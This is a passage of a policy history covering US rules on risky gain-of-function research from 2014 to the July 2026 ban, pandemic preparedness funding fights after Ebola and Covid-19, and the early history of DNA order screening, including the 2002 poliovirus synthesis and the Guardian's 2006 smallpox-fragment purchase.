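In June 2014 the CDC disclosed that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax because a laboratory had not properly killed the bacteria before sending them to colleagues. In July a government scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storage room on NIH's campus. The CDC then admitted that one of its laboratories had contaminated a sample of mild bird flu with H5N1 and shipped it to another laboratory.

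Nobody fell ill, and none of the accidents involved gain-of-function research, but they undermined the argument that the best American laboratories were too careful to let a dangerous virus escape. In July critics of the ferret studies, including the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, then at Harvard, called for a halt to creating new potential pandemic pathogens until someone had properly assessed the risks. This was coupling in Kingdon's sense, because the critics attached a proposal they already had to the accidents, a problem that officials could not ignore.

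On October 17, 2014, the White House announced a pause in new funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The pause lasted more than three years, while consultants assessed the risks and the advisory board debated what should replace it. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause on December 19, 2017, when HHS adopted a new review system.

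Under the 2017 system, an HHS committee reviewed proposals that were likely to create an enhanced version of a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. The committee saw only the projects that NIH and other funders sent it, which were a handful, and HHS did not publish its members' names. In early 2019 the public learned that the committee had approved further bird-flu work by both Kawaoka and Fouchier. The 2014 window therefore led to a halt and then to a permanent review procedure, which allowed the two laboratories that had started the argument to continue their work.

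### How Covid-19 made the question partisan

Covid-19 appeared in late 2019 in Wuhan, a Chinese city whose virology institute studied bat coronaviruses. NIH had paid for some of that work through an American nonprofit, EcoHealth Alliance. Some scientists and officials suspected that the virus had escaped from the institute, while others thought it had come from animals sold at a market. The origin remains unsettled, and American intelligence agencies have disagreed about it, mostly with low confidence on either side.

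Before 2020 the argument over gain-of-function research was mainly between scientists, and neither American party had a clear position on it. That changed partly because of a dispute over what the term meant. In 2021 Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, accused Fauci of lying to Congress by denying that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan. Paul was using the ordinary meaning of the term, while Fauci was using the narrow definition from the 2017 system, which few people outside virology had read. NIH had decided under that system that the experiments did not need special review. In May 2024 NIH's deputy director, Lawrence Tabak, told a House subcommittee that NIH had funded such research in the generic sense of the term.

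People's views on the research increasingly followed their views on Fauci, lockdowns and masks. Many Republicans saw new controls as a way to hold NIH to account, while many virologists saw them as punishment for an accident that might never have happened. Research controls and the origin of Covid-19 became hard to discuss separately. The Senate hearing record *Senate Hearing 118-376* reprints the 2024 research policy alongside the intelligence agencies' updated assessment of where Covid-19 came from. There was still some cooperation between the parties, and Paul's main bill on research controls had a Democratic co-sponsor, Gary Peters of Michigan.

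### The 2024 policy and the order that replaced it

The Biden administration published a new policy in May 2024, more than four years after the pandemic began. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributed it to the pandemic and to concern about the American-funded studies in Wuhan. The policy brought more experiments under special review but was narrower than a proposal from the year before. West and Bohn (2025), in *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research*, explain that it merged the earlier systems into one with two categories, dual-use research and work on enhanced pandemic pathogens. It also barred federal funding for either category in seven countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

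The government gained no direct control over privately funded research. But Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the New York Times that institutions receiving any federal money for life sciences were supposed to apply similar oversight to their other projects. This gives the government considerable influence, since few large universities do without federal grants, but it does not cover companies or foundations that never take them.

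Universities had a year to prepare for the 2024 policy, which was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, according to NIH's *News & Announcements*. On May 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to revise or replace the policy. The deadline was 120 days later, on September 2, 2025, according to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)* page. The executive order also dealt with the screening of DNA orders.

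NIH acted quickly on the suspension. In June 2025 it told grant holders that it would immediately end funding for risky gain-of-function research and gave them until the end of the month to say whether their projects complied, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*. Scientists had a few weeks to classify their own work under a definition that several experts had already called vague. Even Lipsitch, who had asked for stricter oversight for years, gave the order only cautious support, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported.

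OSTP approved the replacement policy on July 20, 2026, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from ASPR, the HHS office for health emergencies. That was 321 days after the deadline, and the policy became public on July 28. By then, the suspension, which the order had presented as short, had lasted more than fourteen months.

### What the July 2026 policy bans

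The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research at home and abroad. The ban covers projects that both seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes and could cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or serious losses in farming.

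The seven outcomes are close to the seven effects in the 2012 policy. They include making an agent more harmful, helping it spread, letting it infect new kinds of host, weakening vaccine protection, and recreating an extinct pathogen. Officials also count creating mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary cells. The 2026 policy differs mainly in dropping the list of agents and replacing a review with a ban.

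| Rules | Research covered | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 policy | Seven kinds of effect, with 15 listed agents | The funding agency |
| 2017 system | Enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic | The funding agency, after advice from an HHS committee |
| 2024 policy | Dual-use work on a longer list of agents, and enhanced pandemic pathogens | The funding agency, with a further departmental review for enhanced pandemic pathogens |
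| 2026 policy | Seven kinds of outcome, with any biological agent | No federal funding if the work meets the definition; in doubtful cases a single review body advises the agency |

Doubtful cases, called "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, are projects that experts would give a "non-trivial likelihood" of producing one of the outcomes. Before an agency can fund one, the scientist and a university committee must write a full assessment of risks and benefits and a plan to reduce the risks, and a new federal review body must consider both. The plan must change the experiment so that it stays outside the ban.

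The ban also covers any life sciences research in a "country of concern" or by a listed foreign person or institution working outside the United States. Projects in other countries that could threaten American health or security need a check on whether local oversight is good enough. Officials had 120 days to draw up the lists.

Research done entirely on a computer is exempt from the 2026 policy unless it involves a listed country, person or institution. The controls apply once a scientist proposes to make a dangerous computer-designed agent. A scientist with federal money can therefore use a biological design tool to design such an agent and publish the result, but cannot use federal money to build it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that OSTP will convene a group to watch how AI is changing biology, although the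 administration had warned a year earlier that AI could help people synthesize harmful pathogens.

### Who decides, and the penalties

The agencies that fund the research set up the new review body, and its members include officials, though the government calls it "independent". It makes recommendations, normally within 90 days, and the funding agency makes the final decision. It has to publish its members' names and an annual report, which is more than the 2017 committee did. It may also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists have declared that their work raises no concern.

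Some critics had wanted to take the decision away from NIH. *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argued for an outside commission with final authority to approve grants. According to GAO, bills introduced in both chambers of Congress in March 2025 would have created an independent board to review and approve funding. The 2026 policy is weaker than these proposals, though White House clearance of every agency's plans does limit NIH's freedom.

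The penalties are much heavier than before. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose current grants and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years. A scientist whose work may have crossed into banned research must stop immediately and notify the agency within 24 hours. Failing to recognize the problem can also bring penalties, and the government may treat one researcher's violation as the employer's.

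Universities also face a legal risk under the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue anyone who obtains federal money through false statements and recover up to three times its losses. The new policy makes compliance a condition that matters to payment, which is one of the things the government would have to show in such a case. The law-firm summary on Mondaq (2026) warns institutions about this risk and advises them to develop defensible procedures for distinguishing banned projects from those that only need review.

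The ban does not apply to research that gets no federal money. A university with federal grants must look for risky projects paid for by others and report them each year, but it can let them continue. Officials acknowledge in a footnote that stopping all such research would take a new law.

### The objections and the government's case

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) argued that the government had defined several categories of research so broadly that shutting them down would hurt the country's ability to respond to outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the United States should invest in safer facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Other infectious-disease and biosafety specialists made much the same case in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New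 Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026).

People who want strict controls also have doubts about the wording. Lipsitch said the possible ways of applying the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. He seems to be right. Scientists routinely adapt viruses to mice so they can test vaccines, and this changes the range of hosts a virus can infect. They also breed drug-resistant bacteria to see how resistance develops. Whether the ban covers such work depends almost entirely on whether the work "could" have serious consequences for society, and university lawyers and virologists may interpret that word differently.

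A footnote adds to the confusion by instructing reviewers to weigh a project's contribution to medicines and vaccines against the possible harm. This implies that a valuable enough experiment might escape the definition, but the policy's opening passage describes research that nobody should do under any circumstances, and an agency could cite either passage.

Officials mainly argue that the risks of some experiments cannot be justified, however well a laboratory runs them. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), director Jay Bhattacharya presented the policy as the first explicit ban on research that could endanger American lives. This argument answers Segal only in part. Better training makes an accident less likely, but it doesn't reduce the chance that someone will misuse the published results.

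The case for dropping the list of agents is stronger. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, written for a federation of scientific societies, that the new system classifies research by its possible consequences instead of by the name of the pathogen. A list is easy to follow, but it is always based on the dangers people already know about, and the 2012 list contained no coronaviruses. The drawback of the new system is that every biologist with a federal grant now has to consider the possible consequences of their research, a question that used to concern only a few laboratories.

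Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the 2026 policy. He believes it would prohibit experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, as well as the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus, and he approves of making the lead scientist responsible. He seems right about Fouchier's and Kawaoka's ferret studies, since their aim was to make a dangerous virus spread more easily among mammals.

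### Waiting for the guidance

The strictness of the ban will depend on instructions that each agency has to write. The policy gives two deadlines for them, 180 days in one section and 120 days in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant holders, uses the shorter one, which fell on November 17, 2026. The review body was due by October 18. Until the instructions and the review body are both in place, NIH is keeping on hold all the research it flagged in 2025, including projects that the review body might clear.

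NIH seems to have missed the November date. Late that month, Harvard Medical School was still advising institutions to watch for the guidance on *Immediate*, its web page that tracks research rules. NIH had issued its instructions on DNA screening on November 13. It had also published *Request for Comment* (2026), a separate draft policy on laboratory safety that would cover all biological hazards but does not explain how to apply the ban.

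The delay matters more to people who want risky projects separated from harmless ones than to people who want the research stopped. A scientist whose harmless project NIH flagged by mistake in 2025 had no review body to appeal to, and the pause had no end date.

### Was Covid-19 a warning that failed?

In 2022 Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, treated gain-of-function research as a test of how governments respond to warnings. Covid-19 had killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, and the research had no large industry behind it, only a small number of scientists, many of them publicly funded. He argued that if governments could not agree to ban it under those conditions, they would not control AI, where the commercial pressure to continue is enormous and the danger is harder to demonstrate.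 He thought advocates had tried hard since the pandemic and achieved almost nothing.

Soares's description of the results is now out of date. The United States tightened its rules in 2024, halted the funding in 2025 and banned it in 2026. People who disagreed with him at the time pointed out that campaigners often need six to ten years to win a major reform, and the ban came about six and a half years after the first Covid-19 cases. An advocate who agreed with him and gave up in 2022 would have left shortly before the government began to act.

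The policy still falls well short of the global coordination Soares was asking about, because it is one country's decision about its own money. Private laboratories can continue, as can any foreign laboratory with other funding. Even a perfect policy in 2026 would have come too late if another pandemic had started in a laboratory in 2023, and Soares's concern about AI was that governments might not get several years to react.

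The reasons for the change also give his argument some support. The list of worrying experiments had existed since 2004, and the evidence on Covid-19's origin was still inconclusive in 2025, but the people in office had changed. Trump had returned to the White House, and Bhattacharya, a prominent critic of lockdowns, had taken over NIH, which many Republicans blamed for its part in the Wuhan research. In Kingdon's terms, the politics stream had moved, while the problem and the proposal had barely changed. The pandemic also contributed. Without it, few politicians would have had strong feelings about virology grants, and it had already led the Biden administration, which had no quarrel with Fauci, to tighten the rules.

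The 2014 accidents suggest a different explanation for the delay. They harmed nobody, yet a funding pause followed within about four months. Everyone agreed on what had happened, the laboratories at fault belonged to the government, and Lipsitch's group had a specific request. Covid-19 was far worse but much harder to interpret. A laboratory escape would be a warning about risky research, while an animal origin would support Fauci's argument that nature is the greater danger and that scientists should study it more. Experts disagreed about which lesson applied, so Covid-19 was a poor test of whether governments heed a clear warning.

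Soares's comparison with AI still holds in a weaker form. Even with a pandemic, a proposal already written and almost no commercial opposition, the ban depended on who was president. It may also last only as long as later presidents want it to, since Trump set aside Biden's policy without a vote in Congress. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), sponsored by Paul and Peters, would instead create a review board by law. Paul's committee sent it to the full Senate in September 2025.

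## Preparedness money after Ebola and Covid-19

The rules on risky research cost the government little to run. Preparing for outbreaks costs more, because laboratories, stockpiles and vaccine makers need money every year, even when there is no outbreak. Congress created a large emergency fund after the Ebola epidemic of 2014, but the part meant for future outbreaks had an end date. After Covid-19, which did far more damage, the White House drew up a $65 billion plan, but Congress never created the fund the White House had asked for.

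### Ebola and the Global Health Security Agenda

In 2014 Ebola spread through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, in an epidemic that killed more than 11,000 people. Doctors in the United States diagnosed four cases, and one of those patients died. The cases caused alarm in the weeks before the congressional elections that November. The day after the elections, President Obama asked Congress for about $6.2 billion, and in mid-December Congress approved about $5.4 billion. Congress was able to act this quickly partly because it put the money in a must-pass spending bill.

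Most of the money paid for fighting the epidemic, but about $600 million went to the CDC to help other countries detect and stop outbreaks. The United States and more than two dozen other countries had already planned this work under the Global Health Security Agenda, which they launched in February 2014, weeks before the World Health Organization announced the epidemic. Members set targets for areas such as laboratory testing and the training of epidemiologists, and outside experts score their progress. The agenda had little money of its own until its supporters could present it as a response to Ebola. Obama's government then promised $1 billion over five years for work in 17 countries.

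The CDC had until September 2019 to spend its share. In early 2018, with no replacement funding expected, it planned to scale back its work in 39 of 49 countries. One of the 39 was the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where an Ebola epidemic that began that August killed about 2,300 people. Congress had softened the planned cuts in March 2018 by adding about $50 million a year to the CDC's regular budget for global health security.

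Officials had also treated the fund as a reserve for other purposes. In February 2016 Obama asked for $1.9 billion to fight Zika, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause birth defects, and Congress took seven months to approve $1.1 billion. While it waited, his administration moved about $500 million of unspent Ebola money to Zika. In May 2018 the Trump administration proposed canceling another $252 million of the Ebola money, on the same day that Congo reported an earlier, smaller Ebola outbreak. It dropped the proposal a month later.

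### Emergency money and yearly appropriations

Congress usually exempts emergency spending from its yearly budget limits. No other program has to lose money, so members can agree quickly. But the emergency money does not raise the starting point for the next year's budget. When it runs out, supporters have to win a permanent increase, and under a spending limit this usually leaves less for other programs in the same bill, such as medical research or schools.

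Temporary money is also poorly suited to some kinds of preparation. It can buy masks, drugs and field hospitals, but a health department can't easily offer a permanent job on a grant that ends in two years. Factories are also hard to sustain on temporary money. White House officials wrote in 2021 that a country cannot keep vaccine plants idle and reopen them in a pandemic, so the plants need other products to make in ordinary times. Murphy (2026) reports in *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness* that Julie Gerberding, a former CDC director, has complained of "boom and bust" funding.

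A third route is budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve several years of spending by a simple majority. Most other bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. The Biden administration chose reconciliation for its pandemic plan because Democrats could pass it without Republican votes, but only if no one on their own side voted against it.

### The White House directorate

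After Ebola, Obama's staff set up a Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense on the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president. In May 2018, a month after John Bolton became Trump's national security adviser, the directorate's head left. Bolton merged the directorate into a larger one that also covered arms control and weapons of mass destruction.

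The change attracted wide attention only in March 2020, when two former officials argued about it in the Washington Post. Beth Cameron, the directorate's first head, wrote that Trump had closed the office responsible for preparing for a pandemic. Tim Morrison, who had run the merged directorate, replied that the office had not been dissolved and that the reorganization had removed duplication and kept the experts. Both accounts are largely true, because staff still worked on biological threats but no senior White House official had health security as a full-time job.

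It is harder to say whether this worsened the American response to Covid-19. Security council staff received warnings about the virus in January 2020, so a lack of information was probably not the main problem. The old directorate might have helped by getting the president to act on those warnings. President Biden re-established it on his first day in office, and Cameron returned to lead it. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Call by Office of Science and Technology Policy Director* (2021), she described its job as quickly bringing dangerous outbreaks to the attention of the president's top advisers. But this works only if the president wants to listen, and Trump was publicly playing down the virus well into March.

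### The American Pandemic Preparedness Plan

Biden's first large law, the $1.9 trillion American Rescue Plan of March 2021, included $10 billion to prepare for future pandemics, according to Common Dreams (2021). At the end of that month the White House proposed another $30 billion over four years. Tom Frieden, who headed the CDC under Obama, told The Hill that "we will not have another moment like this in our lifetimes". NY1 (2021) reported that Elizabeth Warren and six other Democratic senators asked party leaders in July for at least $30 billion.

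On September 3 the White House published a much larger plan, *American Pandemic Preparedness* (2021). It would cost $65.3 billion over seven to ten years, on top of existing budgets. Vaccines would take $24.2 billion, treatments $11.8 billion and diagnostic tests $5 billion. The goal was to design, test and authorize a vaccine against any human virus within 100 days of detecting a threat, and to have enough for every American within 130 days. Preventing laboratory accidents and biological weapons would get $2 billion, about 3 percent of the total. Another $2.8 billion would strengthen other countries' defenses.

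Officials estimated that Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, or an average of $800 billion a year if a similar pandemic came every twenty years. The plan would cost between $6.5 billion and $9.3 billion a year, so it would pay for itself if it reduced that loss by little more than 1 percent. The assumed frequency is probably too high, since the officials' own list of serious viral outbreaks since 1918 contains only three that killed at least four million people. But even with one such pandemic a century, the plan would pay for itself by preventing about 6 percent of the damage. The economic case was strong on almost any assumption, provided the money was well spent, so the plan's failure needs a political explanation.

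Eric Lander, Biden's science adviser, told reporters that the administration wanted at least $15 billion through reconciliation and would seek the rest in later budgets. He was "very optimistic" about getting the $15 billion. The reconciliation bill, Build Back Better, also covered child care, climate and health insurance.

| Date | Proposal or law | Pandemic preparedness money |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Biden's American Jobs Plan | $30 billion over four years |
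| July 2021 | Letter from Warren and other senators | At least $30 billion |
| September 3, 2021 | The full plan | $65.3 billion over 7 to 10 years |
| September 3, 2021 | First installment, through reconciliation | At least $15 billion |
| September 27, 2021 | House bill as introduced | $15.8 billion |
| Autumn 2021 | House bill after cuts | $3 billion |
| March 2022 | Biden's budget request for fiscal 2023 | $88.2 billion over five years |
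| August 2022 | Inflation Reduction Act, which replaced the House bill | None |

The House figures come from *Public Health Infrastructure and Pandemic Preparedness Provisions in the Build Back Better*, an analysis by the health-policy research organization KFF. News reports often gave $10 billion for the reduced bill because they added $7 billion for state and local health departments and the CDC. That money would have helped in a pandemic, but the $3 billion is closer to the September plan's purpose. The $3 billion consisted of $1.4 billion for public health laboratories, $1.3 billion for developing vaccines and other countermeasures, and $300 million for the FDA.

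The entire bill was shrinking by half, from $3.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion, but pandemic preparedness lost about four-fifths of its money. Anita Cicero, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, feared that the plan would become "a smart unfunded mandate", according to The Hill's *Critics say Congress falling short on pandemic preparedness*.

The House passed the bill in November 2021. In December Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat whose vote the party needed in an evenly divided Senate, said he would not support it. The law Democrats finally agreed on in August 2022 dealt mainly with climate, drug prices and taxes. The budget request of March 2022, which was even larger than the original plan, also failed.

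Some smaller sums arrived by other routes. In 2023 the administration put about $5 billion of existing Covid money into better coronavirus vaccines and treatments. Congress raised BARDA's annual budget by about $200 million for fiscal 2023. The March 2024 spending package added $65 million for BARDA and $15 million for the national stockpile, Axios (2024) reported, and took back $4.3 billion of unspent Covid money. These increases were useful, but BARDA's budget was still about $1 billion a year, and the plan had called for several times that for vaccines and treatments alone.

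### Guarding Against Pandemics

The best-known group lobbying for the $30 billion was Guarding Against Pandemics, which Gabe Bankman-Fried ran and his brother Sam funded. Sam had made a fortune from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange he founded. The American Prospect linked the brothers to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to decide how to do the most good. Its supporters often worry about rare catastrophes.

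The group lobbied members of Congress and their staff. When the bill shrank, it asked for an extra $2.5 billion for BARDA. Sean McElwee, whose polling organization Data for Progress worked with the group, pointed out that this was a tiny request in a $1.75 trillion bill. But other groups with programs in the bill could make the same argument.

After Manchin rejected the bill, the brothers planned to bypass Washington with a proposed California ballot measure that would tax high incomes to fund pandemic prevention, according to the news outlet Puck, as quoted by Election Law Blog. In 2022 a political committee financed by Sam Bankman-Fried also spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a pandemic-preparedness advocate running for Congress in Oregon, who lost his primary. Puck reported that the brothers' team lost faith in another candidate, in Vermont, whom they had liked for her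 interest in pandemics, partly because of an awkward video call. A committee tied to Sam and his aides then spent more than $1 million supporting her rival.

FTX collapsed in November 2022 after customers discovered that it could not return their money, and a court later sentenced Sam Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. His brother Gabe resigned from Guarding Against Pandemics within days of the collapse, and the group's interim director admitted that its future was uncertain. ChainCatcher's *Before the FTX Collapse, SBF's Brother Invested Millions to Prevent a Pandemic* reproduces a Washington Post investigation, which found that the brothers' network had been rapidly increasing its spending in the months before the collapse.

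Manchin had rejected the bill eleven months before the collapse, so the collapse cannot explain the loss of the $30 billion. It did hurt later efforts, because the cause lost its richest donor just before Congress was due to renew the main preparedness law, and politicians had a new reason to be wary of anyone lobbying on pandemics. It's unclear how much difference the group would have made. In November 2023, more than 100 organizations urged Congress to renew the law, according to the American Hospital Association, but Congress did not renew it.

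### The PREVENT Pandemics Act and the lapse of the main law

Congress passed one substantial preparedness law after Covid-19, the PREVENT Pandemics Act. Its authors were Patty Murray, a Democrat, and Richard Burr, a Republican who had sponsored the 2006 preparedness law. Their Senate committee approved it by 20 to 2 in March 2022, and Congress attached it to the yearly spending bill that December, weeks after FTX collapsed. The act required Senate confirmation of future CDC directors, changed how the government collects health data and manages the stockpile, and created a White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. The final version dropped the committee's proposal for an independent commission on the pandemic and provided very little new money.

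Congress wrote the office into law to protect it from the kind of reorganization that Bolton had carried out by himself. A president cannot abolish such an office without Congress but can decline to staff it, and the second Trump administration left it almost empty in 2025. The office's first director, Paul Friedrichs, calls for a new biopreparedness office within the National Security Council, with influence over agency budgets, in *American Biodefense* (Friedrichs 2026), a report he wrote with a working group at a Washington think tank.

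The older law, the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006, fared worse. Congress renewed it in 2013 and 2019, but many of its provisions expired on September 30, 2023. A Senate committee had approved one of the earlier renewals 22 to 1, according to the Pink Sheet's *Biodefense Bill Moving In Senate; Still Debate Over Best Approach For Flu*. Burr, the senator who knew the law best, had retired by the time it expired. Bernie Sanders, the new committee chair, promised to build on Burr and Murray's work, Serebrov (2023) reported, but the parties disagreed about whether the renewal should also address drug shortages. Axios reported in January 2024 that repeated government funding deadlines had taken up much of the remaining time.

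Congress kept some provisions going through stopgap bills, first until January 2024 and then until the end of that year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2024). The 2025 edition records a further extension to September 30, 2025. Congress came closest to a full renewal in December 2024, when party leaders included one in a large end-of-year package. They removed it, along with many other provisions, after members of Trump's transition team objected to the size of the package.

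On November 24, 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Republican, introduced a new renewal bill (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act*, 2026). If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, the bill will die and the sponsors will have to introduce it again. The administration also wants states to take over more responsibility for supplies and planning, which could change what a renewal contains.

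The lapse has not shut the programs down, because Congress can fund a program whose authorization has expired. But the lapse makes them easier to cut and harder for companies to plan around. Trump's budget request for fiscal 2026 would have cut about $3.4 billion from $30.3 billion of biodefense funding, by Friedrichs's count. It also proposed ending the CDC's preparedness programs on the grounds that states could run them better. Congress rejected nearly all the major health cuts, CT Mirror (2026) reported, and so kept funding preparedness even though members could not agree on a new preparedness law.

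### Explanations for the failure

Many advocates blame fatigue. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, suggested in 2021 that Congress had "amnesia" about the worst of Covid-19, and Madhav, Mazet and colleagues describe a cycle of "panic and neglect" that the pandemic did not break. This explanation fits 2024, when most of Congress had moved on, better than 2021, when Covid-19 was still killing more than 1,000 Americans a day while Democrats were cutting the bill. People may have been tired of the subject in 2021, but they had not forgotten it. If fatigue already played a part then, it was probably because people wanted the current pandemic to end before they thought about another one.

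Competition from other programs explains more of what happened in 2021. Democrats had to halve their bill, and they protected the parts that voters would notice. Common Dreams compared preparedness with dental benefits for older people, which AARP, a large lobby for retired Americans, would have defended loudly. Gabe Bankman-Fried reportedly said in a 2022 talk that party leaders had asked members of Congress for their top three priorities, and that few if any named pandemic preparedness. This is a secondhand account of a claim by an interested party, but it would explain why preparedness lost a much larger share of its money than the bill as a whole. A vaccine that arrives in 100 days would benefit everyone, but few people vote on preparedness because nobody knows in advance whose life the vaccine would save.

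Republican distrust of health agencies helps explain why Democrats had to rely on reconciliation for the 2021 bill, with no votes to spare. It cannot directly explain why the bill failed, since Democrats controlled both chambers and Manchin was a Democrat. Distrust mattered more after Republicans won the House in 2022. The Paragon Health Institute, a conservative research group, urged Congress to keep the 2023 renewal narrow and to prefer private-sector solutions. The House committee split along party lines that July, though the Senate committee approved its own version 17 to 3. Distrust therefore made agreement harder but did not rule it out, especially as the PREVENT Pandemics Act had passed with support from both parties. Republicans who voted for that act were approving new powers and offices, but very little money.

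Some members also thought Congress had already spent enough. Covid relief laws had cost trillions of dollars, including the $10 billion for future pandemics. In March 2022, 36 Republican senators asked Biden to account for the earlier money before they would consider more. That month Democratic leaders dropped $15.6 billion for vaccines and treatments from a spending bill, after their own members refused to fund it with relief money promised to the states. Lander answered that fighting the current pandemic and preparing for the next one are different tasks. Most relief money did go to wages, businesses, hospitals and other immediate needs, but the distinction is hard to defend in public when billions remain unspent.

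Timing gets less attention than any of these, but it may have mattered as much. The best opportunity was probably the American Rescue Plan, which Democrats passed in March 2021, when the pandemic dominated politics and few of them were worried about the total cost. The White House published its detailed preparedness plan six months later. But the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a private panel of former officials, had already proposed a similar program in January 2021, at about $10 billion a year for ten years. Adding $30 billion to the American Rescue Plan would have increased its cost by less than 2 percent.

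## Screening of DNA orders before AI

Screening DNA orders costs the government much less than vaccine plants and stockpiles do, because the companies that sell the DNA do most of the screening. A federal advisory panel recommended compulsory standards in 2006, but industry and government built a voluntary system instead. The United States had no lasting federal requirement until November 2026, when a White House policy required federally funded researchers to buy only from approved suppliers (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*).

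### How a company checks an order

*Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* (Williams and Kane, 2023) describes the procedure the government has recommended since 2010. The company confirms who the customer is and checks the name against government lists of people and organizations barred from such purchases. Staff also watch for warning signs, such as a customer who has no clear need for the DNA or who asks for unusual secrecy.

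Software then compares the ordered sequence with a database of known ones. If the closest match comes from a dangerous pathogen or toxin, a specialist at the company reviews the order. Staff may ask what the DNA is for, look up the customer's published research, or call the safety officer at the customer's institution. If they still have doubts, they can consult the FBI, and they can always refuse the sale. The 2010 guidance advised companies to keep their records for eight years, which is how long prosecutors have to bring charges for illegal possession of a biological agent.

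Most flagged orders turn out to be harmless, because people who develop vaccines and tests need DNA from dangerous microbes. Sarah Carter, a science policy consultant interviewed for *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*, said that checking the customer may therefore matter more than checking the sequence. She added that there is no solid consensus on who counts as a legitimate customer, so two careful companies could decide differently about the same order.

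Better screening software also would not stop anyone from taking a pathogen from nature or a laboratory freezer. Skeptics add that turning purchased DNA into a working virus takes practical skill that people don't learn from a manual.

### Who pays for the checks

Companies pay for screening themselves, and the expensive part is specialists' time. The price of DNA has fallen sharply, but specialists' hourly cost has not. If checks add an average of $5 to each order, a company that screens has to charge 5 percent more on a $100 order than one that doesn't. On a $20 order, the difference is 25 percent, and a laboratory on a tight budget may well choose the cheaper seller.

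A company that doesn't screen orders also benefits when its competitors do, because an attack using purchased DNA would probably turn customers and politicians against the whole industry. Companies that already screen therefore have a commercial reason to want a law that binds everyone. Even without such a law, a company has a reason to screen, because it could face legal liability if it supplied an attacker.

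Several groups have tried to lower the cost of screening. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) presents the Common Mechanism, free software that looks for worrying sequences and clears genes known to be harmless. SecureDNA, which began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2019, is another free system and encrypts orders so that customers need not reveal their designs. Both reduce false alarms, but someone still has to decide whether to trust the customer.

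### Poliovirus in 2002 and the 1918 influenza virus in 2005

In 2002, scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook announced that they had made infectious poliovirus from purchased DNA and a published sequence. Specialists had expected this to be possible. But Eckard Wimmer, who led the work, told the *New York Times* it was a warning that terrorists could make biological weapons "without needing the real thing".

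A few companies were already moving toward screening. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that after the anthrax letters, the DNA seller Blue Heron Biotech agreed to test software that compared orders with the genomes of select agents. In 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church proposed that every company screen its orders, and that a national clearinghouse investigate suspicious ones and look for related orders placed with other sellers.

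Congress did not take up Church's idea. In December 2004 it passed a law that made producing or acquiring the smallpox virus without permission a crime, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the harmless relative used in smallpox vaccine. DNA companies worried that filling an ordinary order might be a serious crime, and the government's biosecurity advisers later recommended repealing the law.

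In October 2005, government scientists reported that they had rebuilt the influenza virus that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, the panel that later reviewed the bird-flu papers, examined the work before publication and supported releasing it. The CDC added the rebuilt virus to the select agent list that month. The listing controlled who could hold the virus and gave companies that screened against the list another genome to look for, but it did not require any company to screen. The DNA industry had no joint body on security at the time and did not respond collectively.

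### The Guardian's smallpox fragment

In June 2006 the British newspaper *The Guardian* reported that one of its journalists had bought a small piece of smallpox DNA by mail, using an invented company name and having it sent to a house in London. The piece was 78 letters long, out of about 185,000 in the whole genome, and he had consulted scientists to make sure it was harmless. The article showed that many companies checked orders only sometimes or never, but it did not show that a customer could buy smallpox.

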